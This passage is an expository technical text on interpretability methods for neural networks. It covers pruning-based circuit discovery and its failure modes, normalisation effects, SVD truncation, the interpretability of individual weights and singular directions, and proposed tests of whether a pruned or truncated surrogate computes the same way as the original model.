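Another of Drori's tasks used prompts such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the answer is "him". The prompts used for pruning always paired a male and a female name, so a model could answer correctly either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The original model was right 89 percent of the time on these prompts and 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender. It must have been using the first name, because the rule based on the second name fails whenever the genders match.

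Drori pruned the model 100 times with different random seeds and kept the 77 runs that reached a low loss. In many of these runs, the pruned model gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, so it followed the wrong rule. Someone who ran the method only once could have published a clear, low-loss circuit whose rule differed from the original model's.

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and does not treat the results as evidence against training with sparse weights. The variant also sets removed nodes to zero instead of their average, an important difference from Gao and colleagues' method. Zeroing gave smaller circuits in Drori's models, but Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. One researcher replied under the post that zeroing had generally given larger circuits in their own experiments.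 It's therefore unclear how many of Gao and colleagues' circuits have the same faults.

### How normalisation can hide missing parts

Normalisation may help a pruned model reach a low loss with very few nodes. Suppose 20 nodes in the original each add 0.5 in the direction of the correct token, for a total of 10, and the final hidden state has length 20. Normalisation divides by an amount proportional to the length, so the correct direction makes up half of the result. If pruning leaves only two of those nodes, which add 1 in total, and shrinks the state to length 2, the share is still half, so the pruned model is just as confident with a tenth of the original contribution.

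To prevent this, Drori recorded the original model's divisors on each batch and used them in the pruned model. In the example, this would reduce the share to 1/20. With this change, circuits with the same loss were much larger. But fixing the divisors improved performance on same-gender prompts in the larger of two models and worsened it in the smaller one, so it doesn't solve the whole problem.

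Another reply proposed a harder test: removing random subsets of the unselected nodes, or the subset an adversary picks to raise the loss most, instead of removing all of them at once. In the cancellation example, the adversary would put back the node that subtracts 3, and the apparent rule would disappear. The reply suggests making the adversary choose one subset for a whole batch of inputs, because one that chooses separately for each input may break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise. Its writer also expects this test to make fixed divisors unnecessary.

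### What carries over to truncation and magnitude pruning

Plain truncated SVD and magnitude pruning don't use any task data. If an attention head has 64 singular directions, truncating by size gives at most 64 different copies, compared with the $10^{57}$ circuits above, so it is very unlikely that one of them would perform a nonsense task by chance. When such a copy keeps the original head and still does a real task, the ability almost certainly comes from the original model.

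This protection weakens when the task influences the choice of copy. LASER chooses a matrix and rank by accuracy, and a head fitted to labels learns the answers directly. Wanda and whitening are intermediate cases because they use typical inputs but no labels.

Some of Drori's other worries apply even if nothing was fitted to the task. Truncation can remove one of two parts that cancelled each other, although without an optimiser this is more likely to cause an error than to produce a useful new rule. Reducing an attention head's query-key product to a low rank can flatten its attention, and accuracy may not fall if the values still select the right word. Truncated layers also tend to add smaller vectors to the residual stream, so later normalisation can amplify what remains. Comparing the surrogate's internal values with the original's reveals these changes.

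### What a single weight does across all text

A circuit describes what weights do in one task, but a weight may have other uses. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested MLP weights one at a time on text similar to the training data. They set each weight to zero, found the positions where the predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write short rules describing those positions. For one weight, the rule was that the current word is "import" or "from".

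Each rule was scored by restoring the removed weight only where the rule applied, then only where it did not. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.002, that recovers 80 percent of the increase. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.009, that recovers 10 percent. A rule passed if restoring the weight where it applied recovered at least 75 percent, restoring it elsewhere recovered at most 25 percent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

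They generated about 100 candidate rules per weight and kept the best, so some could have passed by luck. To guard against this, they tested the chosen rule on new text, first on one sample and then on ten:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
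| Pythia-70m, also dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the same work, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. Those figures match the easier test. The gap between sparse and dense models is much larger on the stricter test.

The pass rates partly reflect the limits of the method. The rules consider only nearby tokens, so they can't describe a weight that matters whenever a sentence is about a person. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A passing rule describes when a weight matters but not what it computes, so two weights that matter at exactly the same positions could have opposite effects.

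The last two rows are discouraging for anyone pruning an ordinary dense model, because they suggest that very few of the surviving weights will have a simple use that a person could recognise by examining them one at a time.

### Reading singular directions as concepts

Singular directions may be easier to interpret than individual weights. In a language model, a researcher can interpret an output direction by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix and listing the highest-scoring tokens. In the later layers of GPT-2 medium, researchers judged that roughly 70 to 80 percent of the 50 directions with the largest singular values gave meaningful lists. Deleting a direction also changed the scores of related tokens more than those of unrelated ones.

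A direction can produce a meaningful list without being a unit of the model's computation. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of their directions within the plane they span gives an equally valid decomposition. For example, every perpendicular pair of directions works for the matrix from the first section with 3 in both diagonal positions. When singular values are close but not equal, a small change to the matrix can thoroughly mix their directions. Adding a little noise to the weights and repeating the reading shows which descriptions are stable. For close singular values, only the space that the directions span together is likely to be stable, so any description should be of that space.

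How a component is described also depends on the set of words available. In *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, Liao, Bao and Cao (2026) looked for financial concepts in CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. In an initial run, three attention heads seemed to contain such concepts. But "candlestick" and "head and shoulders" name ordinary things as well as chart patterns, and some of the matches were to colours and anatomy. After Liao and colleagues added 21 descriptions of the other meanings, only one match remained, and it fitted a portrait of a person at least as well as a chart.

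Interpretations of what fine-tuning had changed were more convincing. After the model was fine-tuned on charts with financial labels, directions in 41 of 96 attention heads matched financial concepts. No heads had matching directions when the model was fine-tuned with the same images and settings but generic labels.

### Sufficient for the task or necessary for it

Liao and colleagues then tested how much these changes mattered. They fine-tuned the last six blocks of CLIP and separated the changes to the value and output matrices from all the others. Undoing only those changes tests whether they are necessary. Keeping them and undoing everything else tests whether they are sufficient, given the rest of the pretrained model:

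| Images | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning | Points lost when undone | Share of gain when kept alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial charts | 13.6%, 98.5% | 0.0 | 81% |
| Flowers | 78.7%, 99.0% | 1.5 | 55% |
| Satellite photographs | 47.0%, 97.7% | 1.0 | 87% |
| Aircraft | 31.1%, 74.3% | 6.1 | 43% |

Undoing the value and output changes did not reduce accuracy on charts, even though those changes alone recovered 81 percent of the improvement. The MLP changes alone recovered 99 percent, and either set could correct many of the same mistakes. Undoing the value and output changes did, however, reduce the average gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, from 7.6 to 6.1.

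As a control, Liao and colleagues kept random sets of weight changes, matched in size to the value and output changes in each layer. On charts, the random sets recovered 56 percent of the improvement in loss, compared with 75 percent for the value and output changes. Much of the benefit was therefore spread across many weights, but it also mattered which weights were kept.

They also removed the directions that matched task concepts from the models that kept only the value and output changes. This did more damage than removing random directions in all five of their settings, which included a smaller CLIP model trained on the flowers, but most of the recovered improvement usually survived. Satellite photographs were the only setting where the removal met their standard for a majority contribution, which required eliminating at least half of that improvement.

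Even the damage is hard to attribute to what the model learned in fine-tuning. Removing a direction deletes everything the attention head writes along it, including the pretrained part. In an audit of the chart model, the whole operator was on average 28 times as large as the fine-tuning change along the selected directions. The random directions may also be a weak control. If they came from the full 1,024-dimensional space, they would lie mostly outside the 64 dimensions each attention head can write to.

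A surrogate made by truncation tests only whether the kept directions are sufficient for the task. To test whether they are necessary, one can replace $W$ in the original model with the discarded part, $W - W_r$. If the model still performs the task, the original had more than one way of doing it, and the surrogate shows only one.

### Components that add up to the original weights

Parameter decomposition tries to find better units than single weights or singular directions. It learns a set of simple components $P_c$ that add up to the original weights, and aims for each input to need only a few of them. Let $N$ be the components that an input is supposed to need. One runs the model with

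$$W' = \sum_{c \in N} P_c + \sum_{c \notin N} m_c P_c, \qquad 0 \le m_c \le 1,$$

and checks that the output stays the same for different values of $m_c$. The reply under Drori's post that proposed adversarial removal came from a researcher in this field, who reports that their group first trained with random values of $m_c$ and later with adversarial ones.

SVD also splits a matrix into parts that add up to the whole, but it makes them perpendicular and chooses them by size, regardless of which inputs need them. Truncation then keeps the same parts for every input. Learned components can avoid these restrictions, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that they may reflect the objective used to find them rather than the model's computation. One researcher also saw misleadingly small circuits when pruning graphs built from such components, so careless pruning can mislead even when the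 decomposition is good.

One can borrow the test without learning a decomposition. Replace the truncated matrix with

$$W_r + \sum_{i>r} t_i\, \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad 0 \le t_i \le 1.$$

Each discarded direction is multiplied by a factor $t_i$. Setting every $t_i$ to 0 gives the surrogate, and setting them all to 1 gives the original. If two discarded directions add 3 and −3 to the same token's score, the surrogate and the original agree, but restoring only one of the directions changes the score by 3. Random values of $t_i$ would reveal that cancellation. If the outputs hardly change for any values of $t_i$, that is much stronger evidence than agreement between the surrogate and the original alone that the original also relies mainly on the kept directions.

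### Tests to run on a surrogate

The easiest test is to run the original and the surrogate on the same inputs and compare their attention patterns and activations at every layer. A surrogate made by truncation or pruning has the same neurons and attention heads as the original, so one can compare them directly. The comparison should cover what each activation distinguishes as well as its size. Drori detected the changed roles by checking whether a node still separated male from female names, or questions from statements. Agreement is weak evidence of the same computation where later layers were fitted to compensate for earlier errors, or where a repair trained the surrogate to match the original's activations.

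Similar activations can have different effects, so the next test is to make the same change in both models. For example, a researcher can run each model on a sentence about Leo and replace its activation at the name in one layer with that model's own activation from the same sentence about Mia. If this raises the probability of "she" from 10 to 80 percent in the original but only from 10 to 15 percent in the surrogate, the surrogate doesn't use that activation in the same way, even if both models answer correctly without the change. Repeating the test at several layers and positions shows where the two models begin to differ. Networks A and B at the start of this section would fail this test at their only hidden neuron.

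Any step that involves chance needs several runs. Plain truncation gives the same result every time, except when singular values are nearly equal, but calibration samples, trained masks and fitted heads can vary. The analysis should include every run that meets a standard set in advance, even if the results disagree. Drori's 77 runs showed how often the same procedure led to different rules.

If anything was fitted to the correct answers, researchers should also run the whole procedure on a nonsense task. They can reassign the answers, as Drori did with "is" and "when", then repeat every step that used the answers, including choosing the rank and training a new head. A head can probably learn the new answers easily if the features still contain the name's gender, and its success on the real task would then show only that the information is present. For a mask, researchers should compare how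 many nodes each task needs to reach the same loss. Drori needed 10 nodes for the real task and 30 for the nonsense one, which is some evidence that the model had learned about pronouns. But because 30 nodes were enough for the nonsense task, a 30-node circuit's loss is little reason by itself to trust the circuit.
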